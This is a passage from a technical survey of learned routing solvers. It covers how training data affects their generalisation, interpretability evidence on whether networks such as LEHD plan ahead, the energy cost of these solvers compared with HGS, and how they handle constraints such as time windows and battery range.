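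The stated training range of R is 0.02 to 0.23, but the recipe for generating instances implies a much narrower one. Demands are whole numbers from 1 to 9 and average 5, and the vehicle capacity is 30 + M/5, which gives 40 to 70 for M = 50 to 200 customers. A single customer can therefore take up between 0.01 and 0.23 of a vehicle's capacity, but the average over an instance stays close to 0.07 to 0.13. The networks trained almost entirely on instances in which a full vehicle serves 8 to 14 customers, while routes in set X range from about 3 to 25 customers.

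Vehicle capacity is a plausible explanation, and SIL seems to show the same pattern, since it was trained on long routes and did badly on CVRPLIB instances with shorter ones. The explanation is still untested, because Li and colleagues did not retrain the large network with varied capacities. It also does not explain why the smaller networks, which were trained on the same instances, did so much better.

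### Training on customers that recur

A delivery company usually serves the same customers repeatedly, in changing combinations. A learned solver could in principle benefit from this by memorising the area. Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025), in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, tested this by fixing a large set of customers and drawing 100 of them at random for each instance. They trained each solver once on such draws and once on new random points from the same distribution, then tested both versions on further draws from the fixed set.

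Across three solvers and eight test sets, the version trained on recurring customers had the smaller gap in 13 of 24 cases, or about half. On one TSP layout, POMO's gap fell from 3.3% to 1.7%, but on the CVRP version of the same layout, the gap rose from 1.6% to 7.2% for NeuOpt, the network that exchanges links. Thyssens and colleagues ran each test only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

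Most of the tests also gave the networks little to memorise. Seven of the eight test sets drew from 10,000 customers, so each customer appeared in only 1% of instances. The eighth drew from 200, so each customer appeared in half the instances. Training on recurring customers made two of the three solvers worse on that set.

The paper reports that learned solvers beat HGS by up to 4.2% on one group of CVRP instances with 100 customers. This is hard to believe, because HGS normally comes within about 0.01% of the best known solutions for fewer than 200 customers. LKH-3's results on this group were also within 0.6% of HGS's at every time limit, so both classical solvers would have had to miss much shorter routes on small instances, even with 50 seconds each. A difference in how the solvers received the problem, or in how the distances were added up, seems more likely.

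### Training on more realistic maps

Library maps are not much harder in themselves than random ones, as the simple rules in the survey by Ba and colleagues suggested. The method of Zhao and colleagues needs no training, so training cannot have suited it to one kind of map. Its average gap was 3.5% on 32 TSPLIB maps with 1,002 to 85,900 cities, about the same as on random maps. If networks do worse on library maps because of their training data, better data should help even when the network stays the same.

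*Bridging Synthetic and Real Routing Problems via LLM-Guided Instance Generation and Progressive Adaptation* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a method called EvoReal. OpenAI's language model o3 writes short programs that generate maps. One group of programs imitates the repeated patterns of circuit boards, another produces evenly spaced points and a third produces clusters. EvoReal scores each program by briefly training a copy of POMO or LEHD on the program's maps and measuring the gap on real TSPLIB instances. The language model then combines and modifies the best programs.

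The main training has two phases. The network, already trained on uniform maps, trains first on generated maps with 100 cities and then on the real instances. The network's design and search stay the same.

The best average gaps were 1.05% on TSPLIB and 2.71% on CVRPLIB, both from LEHD with 50 rounds of rebuilding. The TSPLIB average covers 70 maps with fewer than 5,000 cities, 48 of which EvoReal had already used to choose the generators and train the network. The CVRPLIB average covers all 100 instances of set X, 70 of which EvoReal had used in the same way. Neither average therefore measures performance on new instances alone.

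The extended version of the paper gives a fairer figure for the TSP, based on the 22 TSPLIB maps that EvoReal had not used. On these, LEHD's gap fell from 5.52% to 2.21%, and POMO's from 58% to 27%. On the other 48 maps, LEHD's gap fell from about 1.1% to 0.5%, as calculated from the published averages. The relative improvement was at least as large on the unused maps, so LEHD did not merely memorise the test set. However, the unused maps have close relatives among the others. For example, EvoReal had used the circuit board pcb1173 but not the larger board pcb3038.

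Zhu and colleagues also left out each training phase in turn. On maps with 1,000 to 5,000 cities, LEHD's greedy gap was 11.3% without extra training, 8.7% after training only on real instances, 6.1% after training only on generated maps, and 5.4% after both. Most of the gain came from the generated maps, which contain no test instances. POMO improved less when it trained instead on maps from five standard distributions, such as clusters of normally distributed points, so variety alone was not enough to produce the full gain.

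### Network, data and search on the same maps

Zhu and colleagues further trained two networks on the same new data and ran one of them with and without rebuilding, so their results allow a rough comparison of all three factors. The table shows average gaps on TSPLIB before and after the extra training, for 27 small maps and 22 large ones.

| Network and search | Under 200 cities, before | Under 200 cities, after | 1,000 to 5,000 cities, before | 1,000 to 5,000 cities, after |
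|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO, no flipped maps | 5.76% | 1.27% | 71.83% | 35.00% |
| LEHD, greedy | 2.03% | 1.40% | 11.27% | 5.37% |
| LEHD, 50 rounds of rebuilding | 0.33% | 0.30% | 6.47% | 2.54% |

On small maps, POMO's failures came mainly from narrow training data. Before the extra training, its gap was almost three times LEHD's greedy gap, and afterwards it was slightly smaller than LEHD's. EvoReal had used most of these maps, but the effect is just as clear on the five small ones it had not used, where POMO's average gap with flipped and rotated copies fell from 12.6% to 1.3%.

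On large maps, better data and rebuilding each roughly halved every gap. Replacing POMO with LEHD cut the gap by a factor of more than six, both before and after the extra training. The type of network therefore mattered most when the map was much larger than those in training. This factor also reflects the training method, since POMO was trained by reinforcement learning and LEHD on optimal tours.

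Changing the network is one way to improve results on large maps, and training on such maps may be another. Among diffusion solvers, ResizeCO, which continued its training on large maps, did far better on them than a version of GenSCO trained on smaller ones, although the two solvers also differ in other ways.

On the CVRP, training data seems to matter more than the choice of network. After the extra training, POMO's average gap on set X fell from 29.7% to 5.2% and LEHD's greedy gap fell from 12.5% to 4.7%, so the two networks ended up almost level. The new training instances changed the layout of customers, placed the depot in the centre, in a corner or at random, and varied capacity so that a full vehicle served about 4 to 25 customers. The result supports the view that fixed capacities cause many of the failures on CVRPLIB, but it does not isolate the effect of capacity, because EvoReal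 changed all these features together and also trained on 70 of the 100 instances.

Narrow training data explains only part of the gap to classical solvers. Even when retrained on better data and given 50 rounds of rebuilding, LEHD produced tours 2.5% longer than optimal on the large TSPLIB maps, compared with 0.03% for LKH-3. On set X, its routes were 2.7% longer than the best known solutions, compared with 0.1% for HGS. Rebuilding had reduced these gaps from 5.4% and 4.7% with greedy construction, so weak search probably accounts for much of what remains.

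## Do the networks plan? Evidence from inside them

On maps much larger than those in training, LEHD builds far shorter tours than POMO. This may be because LEHD works out part of its route before choosing the next city. The tours alone cannot show whether it does, because a network could also produce good tours by reacting well to the pattern of cities around its current position. Researchers have therefore examined the numbers the networks compute before choosing each city.

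### What counts as planning

A network plans, in a sense we can test, if it represents several later steps while choosing its next one and those representations influence the choice. A network that chooses its next step directly from its surroundings is acting by reflex, even if the step is good.

Being able to predict a network's future outputs from its internal numbers is not enough to show that it plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its future outputs are easy to predict, but producing them takes no plan. Similarly, in routing, the map and the starting city determine the nearest-neighbour rule's whole route, yet the rule selects only one step at a time.

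Hanna and Ameisen also require the representation of a later output to shape what comes before it. For instance, a language model that is about to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with improvisation, in which a model writes a line of verse word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard, because it also looks for signs that the network evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences.

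### Probes, patching and steering

The networks discussed here give each city a vector of 128 numbers at every layer. A linear probe tests whether some fact is easy to read from such a vector *r*. The researcher leaves the network unchanged and fits separate weights *w* and a constant *b*, so that cities with the property in question get a high score:

s = w·r + b

Suppose a probe must predict which city the network will visit two steps from now. Cities F, G and H have the vectors (2, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 1), shortened to two numbers here. With w = (1, 2) and b = 0, their scores are 2, 5 and 2, so the probe predicts G. Researchers keep probes this simple because a more powerful one could compute the answer from the coordinates itself. Even a simple probe needs a baseline, such as the same probe applied to the raw input.

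Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher copies a vector from one run of the network into another and runs the remaining layers. If the output changes, the later layers depend on something in that vector. Ablation is similar, but it replaces the vector with zeros or an average.

Probing and patching can give conflicting results. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) applied both methods to language models completing rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could often predict the coming rhyme from the vector at the line break. But patching that vector redirected the rhyme in only one of the models tested, Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of samples. The other models made almost no use of the rhyme information at the line break, although it was present there.

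Steering adds a chosen direction to a vector. Adding αw/‖w‖² raises the probe's score by exactly α, because w·w = ‖w‖². In the example ‖w‖² is 5, so steering H with α = 5 changes its vector from (0, 1) to (1, 3) and its score from 2 to 7. The probe now ranks H first, but the important question is whether the network's choice changes too.

### Distances, boundaries and clusters

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, used probes to look for two kinds of information in the attention model, POMO and LEHD. The simpler kind was the distance between the current city and an unvisited one. They measured the probes' accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. On 20-city maps, R² was 0 for the initial embeddings, 0.25 for the attention model's final ones, 0.20 for POMO's and 0.94 for LEHD's.

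The attention model and POMO still contain information about distance, despite the low values. Squared distance contains products of coordinates, such as x₁x₂, which a linear probe cannot form. When Zhang and colleagues also gave the probe products of vector entries, R² was already 0.71 for the initial embeddings and rose to 0.93 for the attention model and 0.79 for POMO. LEHD has therefore converted distance into a form that is easier for a linear probe to read.

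The other probe had to distinguish links in the optimal tour from incorrect links to the nearest city. Zhang and colleagues measured this by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random correct link above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, and so did the initial embeddings. The final embeddings gave 0.76 for the attention model and POMO and 0.86 for LEHD. All three networks contain information that helps them avoid a short-sighted choice, but this test covers only a single step, so it would not detect a plan.

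LEHD needs very few of the 128 numbers in each city's final vector. Keeping only numbers 31 and 97 raised its gap on 100 cities from 0.57% to 0.65%. Setting just those two to zero raised it to 60%, while removing two others that had looked important raised it only to 0.62%. Most of the computation happens before LEHD's last step, which reduces each city's vector to one score, so it is not very surprising that so few numbers are needed there. Zhang and colleagues then retrained LEHD with a penalty that favours fewer active numbers, and the best setting reduced the gap on 1,000 cities from 3.17% to 2.87%.

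Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, searched for concepts without choosing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of a network like the attention model. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites each vector as a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original:

z = W₁x + b₁

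x̂ = W₂ · top(z) + b₂

Here "top" keeps the largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Narad and colleagues used four times as many features as the embedding has dimensions and let a tenth of them be active for each city. Because so few are active at once, each feature is more likely to represent one recognisable thing.

Some features were active for cities on the outer boundary of the map, some for cities in dense areas, and others for cities on one side of a dividing line. Narad and colleagues identified these features by eye, from plots that overlay ten maps, and describe their evidence as mainly correlational. Boundary cities on uniform maps always lie near the edges of the same square, so a feature that depended only on a city's coordinates would look much like a boundary feature in these plots. The team also did not test whether any feature affects the choice of the next city.

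### The attention model and POMO sweep round the map

*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) went further and changed the networks' internal numbers to see how the route changed. It studied the published versions of the attention model, POMO and LEHD, which had been trained on maps of 100 uniformly random points, and had each build one greedy tour per map. The attention model and POMO encode the map once and use a light decoder, whereas LEHD reruns six layers at every step.

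Seen from the starting city, POMO's route turned clockwise on average and the attention model's anticlockwise. The other solvers had no preferred direction. A directional preference does not in itself make a tour longer, because a closed tour has the same length both ways. LEHD may still sweep round the map even though its average is near zero, since clockwise and anticlockwise tours would cancel out.

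The networks' routes also differed in how they moved between the edge and the middle of the map. The outermost layer of cities consists of those that a rubber band stretched around all the cities would touch. Removing them and repeating the procedure gives the next layer. Askari and colleagues counted how often a route left the outermost layers, went more than halfway in and came back. Routes from the attention model and POMO did this far more often than those from the other solvers, and the difference grew with the size of the map.

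POMO's choices also depend on the orientation of the map. Across six rotations of the same 500-city uniform map, its best and worst gaps differed by 12.6 percentage points on average. The difference was 5.3 points for the attention model and 1.8 for LEHD.

Askari and colleagues then retrained the networks on clustered points without changing their designs or training methods. POMO still swept clockwise, but it moved in and out within each cluster before going on to the next. The table shows the average gaps for greedy tours.

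| Network | Training points | 100 cities, uniform | 100 cities, clustered | 500 cities, uniform | 500 cities, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention model | Uniform | 4.35% | 41.40% | 20.95% | 51.78% |
| POMO | Uniform | 0.85% | 7.00% | 34.01% | 43.54% |
| POMO | Clustered | 3.18% | 2.61% | 24.56% | 24.71% |
| LEHD | Uniform | 0.57% | 1.49% | 1.62% | 5.41% |
| LEHD | Clustered | 0.85% | 0.45% | 1.36% | 1.91% |

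Training on clustered maps helped POMO on every kind of 500-city map but made it worse on uniform 100-city maps. Even with that help, its gaps of about 25% on 500 cities are very large. The training points clearly affect the pattern that POMO follows, but they do not explain most of the difference between POMO and LEHD on large maps. The sweep may not explain it either, because no one has changed the sweep alone and measured the effect on tour length.

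### What LEHD represents about its next moves

When LEHD chooses a city, its current position attends strongly to the next few cities on its route. Askari and colleagues tested how far ahead this goes by training a separate probe for each number of steps ahead. Each probe had to pick, from all unvisited cities, the one LEHD would visit that many steps later. The table gives the share of correct predictions for probes on LEHD's fifth decoder layer.

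| States tested | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cities, all | 95.6% | 86.0% | 58.1% | 32.9% | 22.4% | 16.7% |
| 100 cities, next city is not the nearest | 83.4% | 68.4% | 39.4% | 30.1% | 19.7% | 15.2% |
| 500 cities, all | 94.5% | 77.7% | 43.6% | 28.2% | 20.4% | 15.4% |
| 500 cities, next city is not the nearest | 78.2% | 56.2% | 30.3% | 22.5% | 17.4% | 13.7% |

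For the attention model and POMO, the probes were nearly perfect one step ahead, as they must be, because the network is about to make that choice. Their accuracy fell sharply beyond one step. Askari and colleagues found the same contrast on the CVRP when they looked ahead only as far as the next return to the depot.

A probe could do well just by reading distances, because nearby cities are likely to come soon on any reasonable route. To control for this, Askari and colleagues use the rows in which LEHD's next city is not the nearest unvisited one. This control is only partial, because a nearby city that LEHD has just skipped is a good guess for the step after.

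The published accuracies allow a rough check. On 100 cities, the one-step probe fails in 4.4% of all states and in 16.6% of those where LEHD passes over the nearest city. Such states can therefore make up at most 4.4/16.6, or about 27%, of the total, and LEHD goes to the nearest unvisited city at least 73% of the time. Now suppose someone predicted LEHD's route by repeatedly moving to the nearest unvisited city. If each step were right 73% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would be right with these probabilities:

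0.73² = 53%, 0.73³ = 39%, 0.73⁴ = 28%, 0.73⁵ = 21%, 0.73⁶ = 15%

The probes do much better than this at two steps (86%) and three (58%), but hardly better from four steps on. The calculation is crude, and a linear probe could not carry out such a chain by itself. Still, the comparison suggests that there is good evidence of information beyond closeness for only two or three steps, not the four or five that Askari and colleagues take as LEHD's effective horizon. A probe given only distances would test this properly, but they do not report one.

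The comparison with POMO and the attention model doesn't remove the doubt about distances. Zhang and colleagues found that LEHD's vectors make distance especially easy to read, so a probe that relied on distance would also do best on LEHD. But Askari and colleagues let the probes for the other two networks use products of vectors, which should have made distance fairly easy to read there too.

### Do the later cities influence the choice?

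To test whether LEHD uses this information, Askari and colleagues took its first and second choices for the next city, P and Q. They forced the network to go to Q, let it continue greedily, and noted the cities it visited two to five steps ahead. Then they returned to the original state and steered the vectors of those later cities along the probes' directions, without changing P or Q directly. If LEHD considers the later part of a route, this steering should increase its preference for Q.

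They measured the change in the difference between the two scores, where *z* is a score before steering and *z′* one after it:

ΔG = [z′(Q) − z′(P)] − [z(Q) − z(P)]

If steering lowers P's score from 4.0 to 3.8 and raises Q's from 2.5 to 2.9, then ΔG is −0.9 + 1.5 = 0.6. The odds of Q against P rise by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8, but greedy decoding still picks P.

With α = 5, steering shifted LEHD's preference towards Q. Two controls had little effect, one using random directions of the same length and the other steering cities much further along the route. The steered vectors stayed close to the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 (1 means the same direction), and the added part was a quarter as long as the original vector. Steering had a similar effect on CVRP instances with 100 customers.

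This is causal evidence, because information about cities two to five steps away changed the scores of cities one step away, but it doesn't show what that information is. If the probe's direction partly encodes closeness, steering may only have made the area around Q look closer or denser. Random directions are a weak control for this because they have no particular meaning. Steering along a direction that encodes distance would be a better control.

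Askari and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they moved the cities instead of using probes. They used only states in which Q had a probability above 20%. Moving the cities after Q closer together shifted LEHD's preference towards Q, and this effect was stronger later in the tour. POMO's preference shifted in the same direction but much less.

But moving those cities further apart had no meaningful effect. A solver that compared the lengths of two planned routes should be less likely to choose Q when the route beyond it gets longer. One explanation is that LEHD would visit the moved cities in a different order, so moving them did not lengthen its route. Another is that LEHD responds to groups of close cities beyond Q without planning a route through them.

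### Where the route has to end

LEHD is trained to find a short path between two fixed ends, so the starting city, where the tour must finish, should affect the route. Askari and colleagues replaced the starting city's vector with that of a city already visited, then measured the largest share of cities that stayed in the same relative order between the old route and the new one. If K–L–M–N becomes L–M–N–K, three of the four cities keep their order and the share is 0.75. They also repeated the comparison with the old route reversed.

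On 100-city maps, when the directions from the current city to the replacement and to the starting city were within 30 degrees of each other, LEHD's new routes scored 0.77 for matching the old order and 0.15 for matching the reverse order. When the directions were 150 to 180 degrees apart, the scores were 0.39 and 0.54, because LEHD had often reversed the rest of the route. POMO scored about 0.96 for the old order whatever the replacement. A network that always sweeps clockwise returns to the starting city anyway, so it has little need to use that city's position.

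The attention model, which also has a light decoder, was more sensitive to the destination than POMO, at least when it chose its own starting city. Early in the tour, its match with the old order fell from 0.63 to 0.38 as the angle grew. So a light decoder alone does not make a network insensitive to the destination. The difference between LEHD and the other two may also come from their training methods.

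The effect of the destination extends well beyond five steps, but this does not necessarily mean that the network has a long plan, because it receives the starting city again at every step. A rule such as "visit the cities far from the end first" would also reverse the route when the end moved, without representing any of the steps in between.

### Comparison with model predictive control

Askari and colleagues compare LEHD with model predictive control, an engineering method from the 1970s that makes a short plan and revises it at every step. For example, a controller for a heating system might use a model of the building to calculate the best settings for the next six hours. It applies only the first setting, then measures the temperature and calculates new settings for the next six hours.

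LEHD resembles this in outline, since it has information about a few future cities, visits one, and runs its layers again. But model predictive control works because the controller searches for the settings that minimise an explicit cost over the whole horizon, and no one has found a calculation inside LEHD that adds up the lengths of alternative routes and compares them. It is also unclear how often LEHD revises a plan, because when a probe predicts the third step wrongly, LEHD may have changed its plan or may never have had one that far ahead.

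### Chess, and the difference between own moves and best moves

The probes for LEHD predict the moves the network will make rather than the moves it should make. This is the right target for detecting a plan, because a network can plan a bad route. High probe accuracy is therefore not evidence that the route is good.

Work on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose network is a transformer, used the stricter target. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports a probe that predicted the optimal move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela finds a single best line. Interventions showed that the network's output depends on its representations of future moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found look-ahead of up to seven moves in the same network, and evidence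 that it considers alternative lines of play.

Even when there is strong evidence that a network looks ahead, it can still choose badly. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's middle layers found the winning move but its final output was a different one. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but the last layers favoured safer moves. Steering the network away from that preference recovered the right move in 71.7% of cases. No one has looked for this effect in a routing network, where a tendency such as POMO's sweep might similarly override a better choice.

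### What search looks like inside a network

The most detailed evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a recurrent network trained on the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of its rules. For every square, their probes predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. They did far better than the same kind of probe applied to the raw board, a baseline missing from the routing study.

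Together, the predictions for all squares formed a visible plan, with paths from boxes to targets. The plan became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps. The network began to solve more puzzles with extra time at the same stage of training as this ability appeared. They also steered the network towards the longer of two routes. Depending on the layer, the player took the longer route in 90 to 99% of the test levels, compared with about 30% when they steered with random directions. For routes along which the player pushed a box, steering worked in 56 to 81% of levels, compared with 4 to 32% with random directions.

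Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how a network of this type builds its plans. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, which lets another path replace it. If two paths compete, the one with the stronger values suppresses the other. Erasing the contents of the 59 channels that store these paths reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%, while erasing those of 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. By strengthening the weights that extend paths, Taufeeque and colleagues also got a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level.

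The Sokoban network searches in a recognisable sense, because it builds alternatives, drops those that fail and improves its plan with more time. Researchers have not yet found any of this in LEHD. The Sokoban network carries its internal state over from one move to the next, whereas LEHD starts again at every city and has only a fixed number of layers to form a plan. Their training also differs, because a Sokoban player that does not look ahead gets stuck, but on uniformly random maps a network can build a good tour from mostly local information. Training on such maps therefore does little to make a network learn search.

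LEHD therefore meets the two-part definition of planning over about two or three steps, provided that its probes detect more than distance. It does not meet the stricter standard of Bush and colleagues, because it shows no clear sign of evaluating complete alternatives. For POMO and the attention model, the evidence suggests something closer to a reflex than to planning, although a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

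Specially designed maps could better distinguish planning from pattern matching. Suppose two possible next cities have the same surroundings for ten steps, but choosing one leads to a much longer tour because it strands a distant cluster. A network that responds only to local patterns would choose badly about half the time. If LEHD chose well, patching the vectors of cities on the way to the cluster could show whether it had represented a route there or had only responded to the cluster's position.

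Askari and colleagues suggest training LEHD to predict several future cities at once so that it can plan further ahead. *Learning with Foresight* (2026) describes a network trained this way, with extra modules that each predict one more step of a known tour. A successful probe would be weaker evidence of planning in such a network, because its training rewards encoding exactly the information that the probe detects. Only interventions could show whether the network's next choice depends on that information.

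## Costs, real constraints and use in industry

A learned solver whose routes are slightly longer than those of HGS may still be the better choice if it costs much less to run. It is trained once, after which each instance takes little computation, and a graphics processor can solve many instances in one batch. A classical solver needs no training but repeats its search for every instance. The learned solver therefore saves money overall only if it costs less to run per instance and solves enough instances to recover the cost of training.

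### How many instances repay the training

Afifi (2026), in *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers*, calculates this number from measured energy use. Let D be the energy that training takes, and let e(network) and e(heuristic) be the energy each solver uses per instance. After N instances the network has used D + N·e(network) and the heuristic N·e(heuristic). The two totals are equal when:

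N = D / (e(heuristic) − e(network))

A network can make up for the energy used to train it only if it then uses less energy per instance than the heuristic. Its energy per instance is the energy for a whole batch divided by the number of instances in the batch, so it can change with the batch size.

Both solvers must also meet a quality requirement, since otherwise a network could win by producing useless routes using very few resources. In the main tests, every solution had to be valid, and both the average and 95th-percentile gaps had to stay below 5%, with an allowance for sampling error. Gaps were measured against the best of three separate HGS runs.

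Afifi tested two neural networks and HGS on CVRP instances with 50 and 100 customers. One network was an attention model trained by POMO's method on four million instances. The other exchanged information only along links between nearby locations and links to the depot. For each instance, the networks built a solution starting from every customer on eight flipped and rotated versions of the map, or 400 or 800 solutions in total. HGS had ten seconds per instance and ran on 16 instances at a time.

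For 50 customers on a workstation, training the attention model took 4.62 million joules, or about 1.3 kilowatt-hours. In batches of 64, the network then used 6.60 joules per instance, compared with 40.69 for HGS:

N = 4,620,000 / (40.69 − 6.60) = 4,620,000 / 34.09 ≈ 135,500

A company with 100 depots that each plan once a day would reach this number after 3.7 years. If it retrained the network before then, it would never recover the cost. The other results for the attention model vary widely:

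| Customers and machine | Training | Network, per instance | HGS, per instance | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, workstation | 1.3 kWh | 6.6 J | 40.7 J | 135,500 |
| 100, workstation, 32-bit numbers | 7.8 kWh | 45.5 J | 40.7 J | never |
| 100, workstation, 16-bit numbers | 7.8 kWh | 14.1 J | 40.7 J | 1.05 million |
| 50, GH200 server | 1.1 kWh | 5.1 J | 169.0 J | 23,200 |
| 100, GH200 server | at least 5.3 kWh | 32.3 J | 168.6 J | at least 140,000 |

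The server looks more favourable to the network partly because its energy figure for HGS includes an idle graphics processor.

Ten seconds is also far longer than HGS needs to meet the requirement. With 50 customers, ten iterations were enough, using 0.184 joules per instance and leaving an average gap of 1.96%, close to the network's 1.78%. With 100 customers, 30 iterations used 1.025 joules and left a gap of 2.88%. Every network setting that met the requirement on the workstation used more energy, at least 1.59 joules for 50 customers and 11.64 for 100. No network could therefore recover the energy used in its training when compared with these short runs. HGS was also faster, taking 2.4 milliseconds per 50-customer instance compared with 30 for the attention model in batches of 64. Short HGS runs also used less energy than every network setting on the server.

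Greedy decoding needs much less energy, but its routes did not meet the 5% limit. When Afifi relaxed the limit to 10%, greedy decoding with the second network met it on 100-customer instances and used 0.119 joules, compared with 0.407 joules for the lowest-energy suitable HGS setting. Offsetting the energy used in training would still take about 103 million instances.

Afifi leaves out the energy the vehicles use, which is likely to matter far more than the energy of computation when someone drives the routes. If a plan for 50 customers involves 100 km of driving in vans that burn 8 litres of diesel per 100 km, the vans use about 2.9 million joules per kilometre. The attention model's plan is on average 1.78% longer than that of HGS after ten seconds, which would add 1.78 km and about 5 million joules. One day of this extra driving would use more energy than the whole training run. Accepting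 longer routes to save computation therefore makes sense mainly in simulations, such as when a planner compares thousands of possible depot locations.

These results come from two small instance sizes, on which HGS finds good solutions almost at once. They are weak evidence about instances with 10,000 customers, where ResizeCO found slightly shorter routes in 23 seconds than HGS found in four hours.

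### Why a mask cannot guarantee a punctual route

Real operations add time windows and other rules that the plain CVRP leaves out. One-way streets and traffic make a trip longer in one direction than in the other. Electric vans have to recharge, and vans in a mixed fleet differ in capacity or running cost, so a plan must also match vans to routes. Each of these can change what a network has to learn. Nasehi, Choudhury and Tanin trained their SEAFormer network separately for each kind of problem, so a company that faces several kinds would pay to train several networks.

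The mask can also fail when customers have time windows, as Bello and colleagues noted in 2016. Suppose one van leaves a depot at minute 0 and drives a kilometre a minute along a straight road. Customer X is 1 km east of the depot and has no deadline. Y is 3 km east and closes at minute 8, and Z is 2 km west and closes at minute 7.

A mask that excludes only customers the van would reach too late allows the van to start with X. A stricter mask that also checks whether the van could drive from X to each remaining customer in time allows this too, because the van could reach Y at minute 3 or Z at minute 4. But after X, the van cannot serve both in time. If it goes to Y first, it reaches Z too late, at minute 8, and if it goes to Z first, it reaches Y too late, at minute 9. The route Z–X–Y would have served all three in time, with arrivals at minutes 2, 5 and 7.

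Bi, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* that checking whether some order of the remaining customers meets every deadline is NP-hard. This is a difficulty when the fleet is fixed, but not when the number of vans is unlimited and a new van can serve any customer on its own, because a network can then always complete its plan by adding vans.

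Battery range is easier to handle. *SEAFormer* (Nasehi, Choudhury and Tanin, 2026) lets a van visit a customer only if its battery would last to that customer and then to the nearest charger or the depot. This works because a van can restore its range by charging but cannot recover lost time.

### Learned solvers with realistic constraints

CaR, a solver by Bi and colleagues, builds routes that can violate constraints and then tries to repair those routes. It is trained to minimize route length plus a penalty for late arrivals. After one decoder builds a route, a second decoder, which shares the same encoder, modifies it in up to 20 steps. When a repair succeeds, the repaired route becomes a training example for the construction step.

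The test was the TSP with tight time windows, in which a single van must serve every customer. The table shows how often each solver failed to find a valid route and its total time for 10,000 instances.

| Solver | 50 customers, failures | Time | 100 customers, failures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3, 100 trials | 11.88% | 7 minutes | 31.05% | 27 minutes |
| LKH-3, 10,000 trials | 0.12% | 7 hours | 0.13% | 1.4 days |
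| POMO trained with penalties | 37.27% | 4 seconds | 38.22% | 14 seconds |
| CaR, 20 repair steps | 0.00% | 52 seconds | 0.02% | 2.4 minutes |

With 50 customers, CaR's valid routes were 0.005% longer than those from the long LKH-3 runs, and with 100 they were 0.15% longer. This is among the best results for any learned solver, because CaR failed less often than a strong classical program and ran hundreds of times faster, although on a graphics card. The classical baselines were LKH-3, OR-Tools and simple greedy rules, with no heuristics made specifically for time windows. CaR had also trained on instances like those in the test. When Bi and colleagues trained it on looser time windows and tested it on tight ones with 100 customers, it failed on 3.5% of instances.

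A mask can also be too strict. In a CVRP variant with time windows, returned goods and a maximum route length, the correct mask excluded more than 60% of customers, and POMO's routes for 100 customers were 7.0% longer than those of OR-Tools. When Bi and colleagues removed the strict masks in training and penalised violations instead, the routes were all valid and 1.6% shorter than those of OR-Tools. CaR's routes were 2.4% shorter than those of OR-Tools, and it solved 1,000 instances in 19 seconds, while OR-Tools took 3.5 hours. The OR-Tools routes were probably still some way from optimal, because extending its run from 21 minutes to 3.5 hours had shortened them by about 2.5%. With 50 customers, CaR did slightly worse than OR-Tools.

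*Rethinking Constraint Awareness for Efficient State Embedding of Neural Routing Solver* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a related flaw in decoders like POMO's. The mask normally hides customers the van can't visit next, both when the decoder gathers information by attention and when it chooses the next stop, but only the second masking is necessary. A customer whose order no longer fits in the van still needs a visit later, so its location can affect where the current route should go.

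Yu and colleagues therefore let attention cover all unvisited customers. Since attention then no longer reveals which customers are currently allowed, they also strengthened the effect of the van's state. From the remaining load, the time and similar quantities, the network computes two vectors γ and β and uses them to adjust the context vector c, entry by entry:

c′ = c(1 + γ) + β

With 100 time-window customers, this reduced POMO's gap only from 4.3% to 3.8%. With 1,000 customers, the gap fell from 69.6% to 22.1%, although the network had trained on problems with 100. The gap for ReLD, which already had a stronger decoder, fell from 19.0% to 16.4%. These gaps are still too large for most practical uses.

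SEAFormer trains on up to 1,000 customers. To save memory, it limits attention to groups of customers at a similar angle or distance from the depot. It also gives the decoder a score for each link, which can reflect travel times that coordinates alone do not determine. Nasehi and colleagues tested it on four kinds of routing problem: those with time windows, charging stops, stops for reloading goods, and travel costs that depend on direction.

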